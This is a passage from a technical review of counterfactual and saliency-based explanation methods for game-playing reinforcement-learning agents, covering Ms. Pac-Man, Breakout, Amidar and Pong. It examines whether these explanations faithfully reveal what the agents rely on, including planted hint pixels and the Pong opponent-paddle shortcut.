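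Chance causes another difficulty, because COViz plays each alternative only once. Suppose that the ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man in 30% of games if she goes right and in 10% if she goes left, and that the two videos are independent samples:

| What the pair of videos shows | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both moves end safely | 63% |
| Right is fatal, left is safe | 27% |
| Left is fatal, right is safe | 7% |
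| Both moves are fatal | 3% |

Most viewers would see no difference between the moves, and a few would see her die after the safer one. Playing each branch a hundred times would solve this, but someone would then have to summarise two hundred videos.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that COViz doesn't directly explain why an agent chose an action. It shows outcomes, and the viewer has to infer what the agent prefers. They therefore also combined COViz with reward decomposition, which supplies the values behind each choice.

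### Saying what differs

In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues proposed a method for describing consequences in words. As Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, a person first defines a set of understandable outcomes, such as reaching the goal, falling into a trap or being near a forest. The method then simulates the agent's own policy and a policy that follows the foil, starting from the same state and running for a fixed number of steps. Each run gives a list of outcomes, and the explanation is the difference between the two lists.

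At the junction, the left run might contain "eats pellets" and "gets away from the ghost", and the right run "eats pellets", "reaches the power pill" and "meets the ghost". Removing the right run's events from the left run's leaves only "gets away from the ghost". An explanation can also report every event that appears in only one run, which adds "reaches the power pill" and "meets the ghost". Both methods omit "eats pellets" because it appears in both runs.

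Someone has to write the list of outcomes, and an explanation can't include an outcome missing from it. Comparing lists can also hide differences in probability. If the ghost sometimes catches her on either route, "caught" appears on both lists and is dropped from the comparison, even though it is three times as likely on the right.

Frost and colleagues (2022) use the term "counterfactual trajectories" for a related but broader idea. They steer an agent into unfamiliar states and show how it continues from there, so that a developer can judge how it will cope with conditions it didn't meet in training. This helps explain the policy in general more than any one choice.

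### Where a different policy would have mattered most

Instead of changing one move, Lee changes the whole policy from some point on. The agent follows its own policy until it first reaches a state s, then switches to a baseline policy for good. It can't undo the change on the next move, as it can in COViz. The impact of s is what the switch costs, measured from the start of the game:

impact of s = (value of the start if the agent keeps its policy) − (value of the start if it switches at s)

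The two courses are the same until the agent reaches s, so the impact equals the discounted chance of reaching s times the difference in value between the two policies from there on. Suppose switching at one junction loses 5 points but the agent reaches it in only one game out of 50, while switching at another loses 1 point and the agent reaches it in every game. Ignoring the discount, their impacts are 0.1 and 1, so the second junction ranks higher by impact, although the first would rank higher by points lost at the junction alone.

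Lee computes the impact from occupancy frequencies, the discounted visit counts that Khan and colleagues used in their explanations. Lee splits these counts into visits before and after the switch. One test was a small grid with a goal worth +1, a lava square worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 per step, where the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. Lee compared the best policy with one that takes the shortest path. The largest difference from a single change of action was 0.066, on a square beside the lava. But the agent rarely reaches that square, so the impact of switching there was only 0.008. The largest impact, 0.029, was on a square next to the start.

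In blackjack, Lee compared the best policy with the dealer's rule of drawing cards until reaching at least 17. The method picked a hand in which the player holds 16 and the dealer shows a 5. A player who stops there wins about 42% of the time, while one who follows the dealer's rule must draw another card, which takes the total over 21 about 62% of the time. This explains well why the agent stops at 16, but the method might have picked another hand if the baseline had been different. The method also works only when there are few enough states to list, so an Atari game would first need its screens grouped. For larger tasks, Lee suggests grouping states manually and combining this with sampling.

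### What else could have been different

The methods so far change the screen, a move or the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that counterfactual explanations for sequential agents should cover more than this. They draw on a model by Dazeley and colleagues of what can influence an agent's decisions:

| What differs | An example |
|---|---|
| Features of the state | With the right corridor empty, the agent would have gone right |
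| Goal | A taxi takes a detour to fetch a second passenger; with the goal of delivering the first, it would have gone straight there |
| Objective | A car that preferred safety to speed would have braked |
| Outside event | If the road had not been blocked, the car would have taken the shorter route |
| Expectations | Under a different law or social convention, the agent would have acted differently |

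The user may also ask what would have changed the next action, a longer plan or the entire policy. Combining these three kinds of result with five kinds of cause gives fifteen kinds of question.

Some of these questions are easier to answer than others. If the taxi's network receives its current goal as an input, anyone can change the goal and run the network again. But if training fixed the car's preference for speed in its weights, no input can change it, and the investigator has to train a second car that prefers safety. The second car may also differ from the first in skill, so its braking doesn't prove that the preference made the difference.

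In earlier work on this problem, from 2021, Gajcin and other colleagues compared two policies trained on different rewards and looked for states where they disagreed about the next action. They kept a disagreement only if both policies were confident in their choice, gave the state a similar value, and gave similar values to the states they reached some steps later. When these values are similar, the disagreement is more likely to reflect different preferences than different abilities. In a driving task, the resulting explanation listed differences such as a preference for lower speed. The filter depends on both policies' value estimates being accurate, and Lee's results on Amidar give some reason to doubt that they are in unfamiliar states.

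The problem is easier for agents that calculate their policy from an explicit model of the task. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) represents that calculation as a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. An investigator can change one variable and recompute everything that depends on it. The variables can be state features, rewards or other parts of the task model, whereas most earlier methods explained decisions using only one of these kinds. The paper's algorithm, MeanRESP, identifies which variables caused an action and scores how responsible each was. It can approximate these scores when calculating them exactly would take too long.

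If a planning car waits behind a truck, for instance, we can find out whether it would have overtaken had waiting carried a higher penalty, because the penalty is a number in the model that we can change before the car plans again. A trained network has no such number to change because, as Nashed and colleagues point out, it doesn't explicitly represent the reward or the rules by which the task moves from state to state. Their framework also identifies the causes of a choice rather than its consequences, so it doesn't replace simulating what would have followed from another action.

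### Similar screens that lie far apart in play

Methods that generate or search for counterfactual states usually prefer states that look like the original. Gajcin and Dusparic show why this can mislead. They used FACE, an algorithm designed for classifiers, to find a chess position in which a certain move would be best. FACE returned a position that looked much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other.

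The same problem arises in Ms. Pac-Man, where pellets don't grow back during a level. A screen with one extra pellet in an empty corridor differs from the original by only a few pixels but can never follow from it. A screen on which all four ghosts have moved differs by many more pixels, yet the game may reach it within a second. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want the distance between two states to include the number of actions needed to get from one to the other, which they call reachability.

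How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to find out what the network responds to can use an impossible scene, although the network may behave strangely on it. An impossible scene doesn't help someone who wants advice, because a player can't act on an explanation such as "The agent would have gone right if there had been another pellet there."

RACCER, the search method from the bike-sharing test, builds reachability into its search. It measures the route to each candidate state in three ways:

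- **Reachability** is the number of actions on the route.
- **Fidelity** is high when the policy being explained is likely to take that route.
- **Stochastic uncertainty** concerns how reliably the route leads to the state when chance intervenes.

Gajcin and colleagues describe three versions. The original combines the three measures into one score and searches a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance also searches forwards from the current state, but uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of action sequences and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best ones. At the junction, it might find that the agent will go right if it first waits six moves for the ghost to leave. RACCER-Rewind starts some moves earlier and changes the actions the agent took from there. It might find that the agent would have gone right if it had arrived at the junction six moves later.

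This matches a distinction from psychology that Gajcin and Dusparic think the field has neglected. A counterfactual says what would have happened if the past had been different, while a prefactual says what will happen if something changes in the future. For a loan applicant, "if you had earned more" and "if you earn more" give the same advice. For an agent, they require different searches, and only the search for prefactuals can still help the agent get out of a bad position.

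In the bike-sharing test, the faster versions produced much less simple explanations. Advance was more than five times as fast as the original version but changed 57% of the state's features instead of 31%. Rewind took about twice as long as Advance and changed 59%. Gajcin and colleagues also had to modify the simulator so that it could restart from any intermediate state, since the search has to try many actions from the same point.

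The fidelity measure favours scenes the agent would normally reach. This keeps the explanation close to the agent's real behaviour, but the clearest contrast may be in a situation the agent usually avoids.

### Changing the moves before a failure

People often ask about an outcome, such as why a car crashed and what would have prevented it. A counterfactual state can give a useless answer to such a question. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a car that hits another vehicle. The car would have been safe in either adjacent lane, but another car was blocking the way to the left lane, so it could only have moved to the right. The picture of the crash doesn't show this, because the explanation is in the moves that led up to it.

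ACTER takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that avoids it. A candidate must prevent the failure when the simulator replays it under exactly the same chance events, such as the same weather. ACTER then tries to do well on four further measures:

- The new actions should be close to the old ones.
- As few actions as possible should change.
- The changes should come late, shortly before the failure.
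- The new sequence should also work when the chance events are different.

These aims conflict, so ACTER collects several sequences, each better than the others in some respect, instead of adding the aims up into one score. One driver might prefer to brake and another to change lanes. ACTER finds the sequences with the same evolutionary algorithm as RACCER-Advance.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on a highway simulation and on a simulated farm, where the agent waters and harvests a tomato plant. They compared it with five simpler methods, each of which picks one important moment and tries random alternatives there:

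| | Highway: ACTER | Highway: best simpler method | Farm: ACTER | Farm: best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures studied | 247 crashes | 247 crashes | 62 dead plants | 62 dead plants |
| Failures with a solution | 89% | 53% | 100% | 92% |
| Average number of solutions found | 2.36 | 1.72 | 2.04 | 1.0 |
| Chance of success under new conditions | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The highway results are convincing. ACTER changed an average of 1.5 of the last five actions, against one for the simpler methods, and found solutions for far more crashes. The farm results are harder to accept. Gajcin and Dusparic claim the most robust solutions in both tasks, but their table gives every method a robustness of 0.0 on the farm. If this is correct, a plan that saved the plant in the recorded weather never saved it in any other. Since many plants died because nobody harvested them in time, an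 error in the table seems possible. The comparison also omits earlier algorithms by Tsirtsis and colleagues that search for alternative action sequences, although Gajcin and Dusparic discuss them.

ACTER's alternative is a fixed sequence of actions, whereas COViz forces one action and then returns control to the policy. A driver following a fixed sequence doesn't react if another car does something new. ACTER therefore shows which actions would have prevented the crash, but not what this agent would have done after one different decision.

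### Would going left have saved her?

ACTER tests a sequence both under the original chance events and under new ones, and the results can differ. Suppose again that the ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man with probability 0.3 if she goes right and 0.1 if she goes left. This time she went right and the ghost caught her. Would it also have caught her if she had gone left?

The simplest method is a fresh rollout, in which we return to the junction, go left many times with new random events, and count how often the ghost catches her. It does so in 10% of the runs. This estimates how dangerous going left is at this junction in general, but it ignores what we learned from the game that was actually played, in which something happened that made going right fatal. A hindsight counterfactual keeps that event fixed and changes only the move.

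The result depends on how chance enters the game. In one possible version, the game draws a single random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a low number means a fast ghost. The ghost catches her on the right if U is below 0.3 and on the left if U is below 0.1. Since it caught her on the right, U must have been below 0.3. The chance that U was also below 0.1, so that going left would have been fatal too, is 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

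The number could instead determine where the ghost goes. The ghost enters the right corridor if the number is below 0.3, enters the left one if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, and otherwise stays away. The probabilities are still 0.3 and 0.1, but the ghost is never in both corridors. If it caught her on the right, it would not have caught her had she gone left, so the answer is 0.

| How chance enters | Risk on the right | Risk on the left | Risk on the left, given that right was fatal |
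|---|---|---|---|
| One draw sets the ghost's speed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| One draw sends the ghost to a corridor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each corridor has its own separate draw | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary play cannot show which row is correct, however many games are played, because each game reveals the outcome of only one move. The two known risks only limit the answer to between 0 and 1/3. Left is fatal in at most 0.1 of all games, so both moves can be fatal in at most a third of the games in which right is fatal.

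Researchers who want a single answer must therefore add an assumption. Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed the Gumbel-max causal model, in which each possible outcome i gets a score made up of the logarithm of its probability and a random number gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side:

outcome = the i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

To answer a hindsight question, one keeps random numbers that fit what happened, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and sees which outcome now has the largest score. In the example, the ghost catches her when g(caught) − g(safe) is greater than log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 on the right, or log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 on the left. The difference exceeds 0.85 in 30% of games and 2.20 in 10%, so the answer is again 10%/30% = 1/3.

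The argument for this model is that it rules out odd reversals. A different outcome can replace the observed one only if changing the action makes it more likely relative to the observed one. For example, a player who survived on the right would also have survived on the less dangerous left. This is reasonable if the ghost's speed is what varies. It is wrong if the ghost picks a corridor at random, because one in seven of the players who survived on the right would then have met the ghost on the left. Outcome frequencies don't support the assumption over the alternative, so it has to come from knowledge of the game.

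Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) apply the Gumbel-max model to whole sequences. They look for the alternative actions that would have led to the best outcome in the same episode, changing no more than a set number of the original actions. Gajcin and Dusparic note that this method and a later version for continuous states handle only discrete actions and define failure only as low reward. ACTER can accept any definition of failure, but it needs a simulator whose random events it can replay.

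A sound replay keeps the random draws the same and lets everything else respond to the new move. In the highway test, Gajcin and Dusparic treat the behaviour of the other cars as chance events that don't depend on the agent, but real drivers would react if the car in front braked. The ghosts that chase Ms. Pac-Man would also turn left if she did, so repeating their exact movements would give a false answer.

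### Going back to a saved Atari game

If an Atari emulator adds no randomness, an investigator doesn't have to choose a noise model. The investigator can save the emulator's complete state at the junction, let the agent go right, then restore the state and force the agent to go left. Going left is either fatal or safe in that game, so there is no probability to estimate.

The risks of 0.3 and 0.1 would then reflect only what a viewer doesn't know, because the ghost may catch her in some game conditions and not in others that look the same on screen. The investigator therefore has to restore more than the picture, including the agent's last four frames and the contents of any memory layer. If the policy chooses its actions at random, the investigator also has to repeat the same random draws, or the agent may make different moves for reasons unrelated to the junction.

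The default setting reintroduces randomness by sometimes repeating the previous action. If the investigator restores the game but not the random number generator, each rerun is a new random rollout, and the earlier move may be repeated at first in place of the forced left turn. She therefore needs many reruns and can report only how often turning left was safe.

If a researcher saves the random number generator's state along with the game, the emulator repeats the previous action at the same moments as before. This gives a true hindsight counterfactual without a Gumbel-max model or any similar assumption, because the emulator's code determines how chance enters the game. The emulator uses a random draw to determine whether to repeat an action, and that draw is the same whichever way Ms. Pac-Man goes.

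That answer holds only for one series of random draws. Going left may have saved Ms. Pac-Man only because the console registered the turn in time. With a delay of a few frames, the ghost might have caught her there too. For advice about future games, a better guide is the share of reruns with new random draws in which she survives.

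## Do the explanations report what the agent relies on?

A claim about what the agent relied on is harder to check than a replay from a saved game. Anyone with the emulator can run the replay again, but nobody can read what the agent relied on from the network's weights. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determines the policy's output, and an unfaithful one can look just as convincing. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by planting a shortcut that the explanation should expose, changing the game to see whether the explanation still holds, or scrambling the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes.

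### A shortcut planted on purpose

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained to cheat. They encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, then trained one group of new agents to copy the expert's moves from these frames. A control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

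After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because the cheating agents' maps were bright at the hint pixels. The control group makes this a good test, because without it one might suspect that the method marks any flickering pixels at the top of the screen.

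It was also an easy test. The researchers knew where to look, and the hint pixels had no legitimate use, so a bright patch there was obviously suspicious. If an agent's shortcut relies on an ordinary object such as a ghost or a paddle, the same kind of map will look sensible.

### Many claims and few experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used these maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

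Some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not. By contrast, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves.

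Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including the ones about aiming in Space Invaders and a "tunneling mode" in Breakout. None of the eight had an experiment of its own. The hint-pixel test supports the method in general, but it doesn't show that these claims are right.

Atrey and colleagues trace part of the problem to the kind of change that a saliency method makes. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

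| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring the ghost |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Moving the ghost slightly, so that it still blocks the corridor |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes along with other things | Using a power pill to turn this ghost blue, which turns the others blue too |

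Most saliency methods distort the screen into images that the game could never draw, and the network's response to these images may be largely unrelated to its response to real ones. People then describe the results in terms of game objects such as ghosts and tunnels, although the methods never moved those objects.

To make such descriptions testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

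{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

At the junction, one could infer from the ghost's salience that the agent has learned to detect a blocked corridor and turns away from it. One can test this claim by moving the ghost into the left corridor. If the claim is right, the bright patch should move with the ghost and the agent should go right.

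### A moved tunnel, a false score and a nearby enemy

Atrey and colleagues applied this form to three hypotheses they had formed by watching saliency videos. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with the A2C algorithm and altered the scenes with Toybox, a rewritten version of the games that lets researchers move individual objects. For every altered scene they drew a blur map, a gradient map and an object map, which shows the effect of painting over whole objects.

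In Breakout, the gap in the bricks was bright, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and steer the ball towards it. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, the brightness weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the brightness still did not follow the tunnel.

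This is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It may still aim at a tunnel in one particular place, because an agent that always digs in the same place may have learned to aim only there. The experiment also measured the map's brightness rather than where the agent sent the ball, so it tests the interpretation of the map more directly than the agent's aim.

**The score.** Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the agent's maps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the agent's own figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

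- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

All four alterations changed how much reward the agent collected, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. Yet the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27 on the object maps, depending on the alteration, and between −0.10 and −0.02 on the blur maps.

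The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant in all but one case, but its table gives very small p-values for three of the four. With a thousand time steps, even a weak correlation is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its p-value. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation.

The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since false scores disrupted its play. But it could not show how the agent used the score or which false scores would do the most harm.

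**The enemies.** Watching the videos, the researchers had the impression that Amidar's enemies became brighter as they approached the player. They checked this over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer and farther away themselves. A negative correlation in the table means that closer enemies were brighter:

| | Ordinary play, five enemies | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
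| Object maps | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur maps | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

(The paper prints one of the object-map correlations as −0.298, but the p-value next to it fits −0.030, so the table here treats it as a misprint.)

Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the maps. That conclusion is fair for the object maps but too strong for the blur maps, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance was probably not its cause. A linear correlation could still miss an effect that appears only when an enemy is a step or two away.

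### Exploratory, not explanatory

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory. A map can help researchers decide what to test, but it is not enough by itself to establish why the agent behaved as it did.

The researchers do not claim that the maps are meaningless. If blurring the ghost changes the logits, the output does depend on those pixels in that frame. The doubtful steps are the later inferences that the network represents a ghost as a ghost, and that this representation produces a whole pattern of play. Three hypotheses in two games also do not show how often such inferences fail. The researchers picked hypotheses that were unusual, interesting or popular, and they call their choice of agent arbitrary.

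Beylier and colleagues agree that earlier work was exploratory. They recoloured the Breakout bricks, which is the kind of follow-up test that Atrey and colleagues asked for.

### Scrambling the weights

When a hypothesis fails in such a test, the map may be wrong or its reader may have misinterpreted it. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) raise this objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* and try to test the maps without human interpretation. They compare five methods, including the blur maps and SARFA, on DQN agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout.

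Their first test comes from work on image classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and computes a new map after each layer. A faithful map should change a lot, because the network has lost what it learned. If the map stays the same, it must reflect something else, such as the outlines of objects in the picture.

The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized. Huber and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps depend much more on the trained weights.

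A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let w_a be the output weights for action a. The blur score is then:

S = ½ · Σ (w_a · Δh)²

If the output weights, which turn hidden features into a choice, are random and independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected score for n actions is ½ · n · σ² · |Δh|². The only part that differs between regions is |Δh|, the size of the change that the blur causes in the hidden layer. A region where this change is large therefore stays bright even when the output weights are random. Scoring a single action and keeping the sign breaks this pattern, because random weights are as likely to lower that action's value as to raise it.

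LIME also did badly on one of the three similarity measures. This is probably because it divides the picture into patches of similar colour, which follow the outlines in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

### Uncovering the screen a little at a time

The second test by Huber and colleagues starts with a hidden screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that output as pixels are uncovered.

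They measured two outputs, since a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. To isolate the second part, they used an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average Q-value of all actions in s)

At the junction, where left is worth 8 and right is worth 3, the advantage of left is 8 − 5.5 = 2.5. Uncovering a bonus that adds 10 to both actions raises Q(left) to 18 but leaves its advantage unchanged. A map can therefore do well on one output and badly on the other.

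The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what covered the hidden pixels. For Ms. Pac-Man, the average scores for advantage were:

| Map | Hidden pixels black | Hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, made with black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, made with blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| A random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA made with black circles was clearly the best when the test used black, but the worst in the table when the test used random pixels. For Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method in the main comparison on the advantage when the test used random pixels. The scores varied a lot from frame to frame.

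SARFA's good results are some evidence that it identifies what matters for the choice of action, which is its purpose. But the scores partly depend on whether the map and the test erase pixels in compatible ways. Huber and colleagues also used this test to choose each method's settings, so the scores favour settings that suit the test.

They noticed that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one. A network's output on an erased picture is evidently a poor measure of how much information the picture has lost, yet most of these maps and tests rely on it.

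Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that passes only positive signals back through the network, failed the randomised-weights test on image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues found that it works much like an edge detector, which needs no trained network. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) defend the method in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, claiming that this finding does not apply to game-playing agents.

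The researchers make a good case for the method as a debugging tool. One of their Seaquest agents scored over 3,000 points despite two programming errors in the part of the network that estimates the value of the state. The score did not reveal the errors, but the maps for that part were strong and chaotic, which helped the researchers find both. Another agent stayed at one depth and shot whatever appeared to its left or right. Fish at that depth were bright on its map and other fish were hardly visible, so the researchers expected the agent to fail if the fish moved differently.

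Their case against the edge-detector criticism is much weaker. It rests on how the maps looked in Breakout and Seaquest, and they list no test with randomised weights. One result even supports the criticism. A related method of theirs produced clear, interpretable features for an agent that had played only 325 games and still chose 75% of its training moves at random. They present this as an early sign of learning, but an edge detector would also produce clear features at that stage.

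Rosynski and colleagues also looked for signs that maps for a specific action would highlight, for example, the fish that the agent was about to avoid, but found none. They suggest that such maps show which objects the network detects, and acknowledge that an agent can detect an object without having learned what to do about it. Their Seaquest agent, for example, responded to the oxygen bar but never learned to surface.

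### Counterfactual states that work for the wrong reason

Counterfactual states seem to have an advantage here, because researchers can measure their validity by running the policy on them and checking whether the network's action changes. But a valid counterfactual state can still give a false impression of why the action changed.

Neural networks are often sensitive to tiny changes spread over many inputs. An adversarial example is a picture altered in this way so that the network's output changes, although a person sees no difference. Such a picture fits the definition of a counterfactual state.

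Suppose that changing one input value by one brightness level moves the gap between Q(left) and Q(right) by only 0.0001 on average. A stack of four 84-by-84 frames has 28,224 values. If the effects add up, changing every value by two levels in whichever direction favors right moves the gap by about 5.6. That is enough to make the agent prefer right when Q(left) was 8 and Q(right) was 3, and nobody would notice a change of two levels out of 255.

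The change is also small by the usual measure, with a straight-line distance from the original of 2 · √28,224 = 336. Removing a ghost and two pellets that together cover 76 pixels, each 150 levels brighter than the background, gives a distance of about 2,600 over the four frames. A search for the nearest picture would therefore return the one with the invisible change.

In the terms of Atrey and colleagues, the adversarial change is a distortion, while removing the ghost changes the game. Generators that draw realistic screens are meant to exclude distortions, but some remain. For example, GANterfactual-RL spread faint differences over its Ms. Pac-Man screens that are about as small as the adversarial change above.

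A generator can also add regularities of its own, as when it turns the ghosts blue even though the agent ignores them. Olson and colleagues designed their system to avoid unrealistic pictures, but a more realistic picture isn't necessarily more faithful to the agent, because it keeps together things that usually occur together, whether or not the agent relies on them.

### Several true answers to one question

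Even a perfect search can leave people with the wrong idea, because one decision can have several minimal changes. Suppose the agent goes left only when all three of these conditions hold:

- a ghost blocks the right corridor;
- the left corridor has pellets in it;
- there is no fruit on the right.

Removing the ghost would make the agent go right, and so would clearing the pellets from the left corridor or adding a fruit on the right. All three counterfactual states are valid, and all are minimal if the distance counts each change as one step. Someone who sees only the first will probably conclude that the agent was avoiding the ghost, while someone who sees only the second will think it was after the pellets.

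Neither has seen anything false, but it is a mistake to treat one sufficient change as the reason for the choice. Showing all the nearest changes, as STACHE does in small worlds, helps prevent this, but a search that returns a single picture leaves out the others. A developer could also pick the most reassuring change to show.

The same property makes counterfactual states useful where a simple saliency map fails. When two ghosts are one behind the other, both stay dark on a blur map, but the smallest change that makes the agent go right removes both at once.

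### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, contains a real shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the paddle's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of more than 99% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

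Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while building agents whose decision rules people can read. The agents, called SCoBots, list the objects on the screen, then calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and finally choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the opponent was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on screen.

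To test whether ordinary deep networks did the same, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The scores of agents trained on normal Pong fell to the level of random play. The agents' saliency maps had shown no sign of this problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because the network has never seen a screen with one paddle and might fail for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues also ran a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This version gives better evidence that the link between paddle and ball mattered, because it breaks only that link and all the objects look normal. When the researchers removed the opponent from a SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play both normal Pong and the version with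 the invisible opponent.

Two earlier papers had partly identified the problem that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared two opponents in a home-made version of Pong, one that always tracked the ball, as the Atari opponent does, and one that tracked it only when it was approaching. Agents trained against the constant tracker did much better, and the paper suggested that they were using its paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reported that DQN agents overfit to the weaknesses of a fixed opponent, and that varying the opponent during training made them more robust. Delfosse and colleagues added a readable agent that showed the rule directly, and tests that removed the cue.

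### Making games easier to expose shortcuts

An agent may do badly on an altered game only because the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by making the games easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and in one of their versions all the cars stand still.

About 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) practised one of 15 games, then played the original and an altered version. They did better on the altered version in 13 of the games, whereas the agents mostly did much worse on it. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep networks, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents with readable decision trees were more robust, losing less than 30% on 9 of the games, but they also did badly on many changes to the rules.

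The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The researchers chose these 15 versions partly because most agents had already done badly on them, so the results cannot show how common the problem is. On a wider set of about 30 versions of 17 games, every algorithm's average still fell, though IMPALA's stayed above human level.

A drop in performance also shows only that the policy depended on something in the original game, not what it depended on. A network that has never seen a stationary car may respond badly to one because it failed to generalise, which doesn't prove that it relied on a particular shortcut. In Pong, the researchers had identified the cue before they removed it, but nobody has done this for most of the other games.

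### Which methods would have exposed the shortcuts?

Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate shortcuts explicitly, because maps show where a network is sensitive but not its reasoning. This is largely right for deep networks, although in Pong the researchers learned what to alter from the readable tree.

In the third case, Kangaroo, the agent pursues the wrong goal instead of using the wrong cue. The player is supposed to climb up and rescue a joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. The table compares the methods on all three cases. Apart from the results already described, its entries follow from how each method works, because nobody has run all of the methods on these agents.

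| Method | Hint pixels | Opponent's paddle in Pong | Punching monkeys in Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | No, it looked normal | No |
| Counterfactual screen from a generator | Unreliable | Probably not | No |
| Search over object positions | Only if the list includes the hints | Yes | No |
| Reward split by kind | No | No | Yes |
| Readable decision tree | If the hints are among its inputs | Yes, for the tree itself | Partly |
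| Altering the game | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A generator would probably fail to reveal the Pong shortcut because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together in nearly all of its training data. To produce a screen on which the agent moves up, it would tend to move both, and a viewer would think the agent was responding to the ball. Samadi and colleagues' object search could move the opponent's paddle alone. Its last step runs the real agent on the altered screen, so it would also show whether the paddle matters to that agent and not just to the student network that imitates it.

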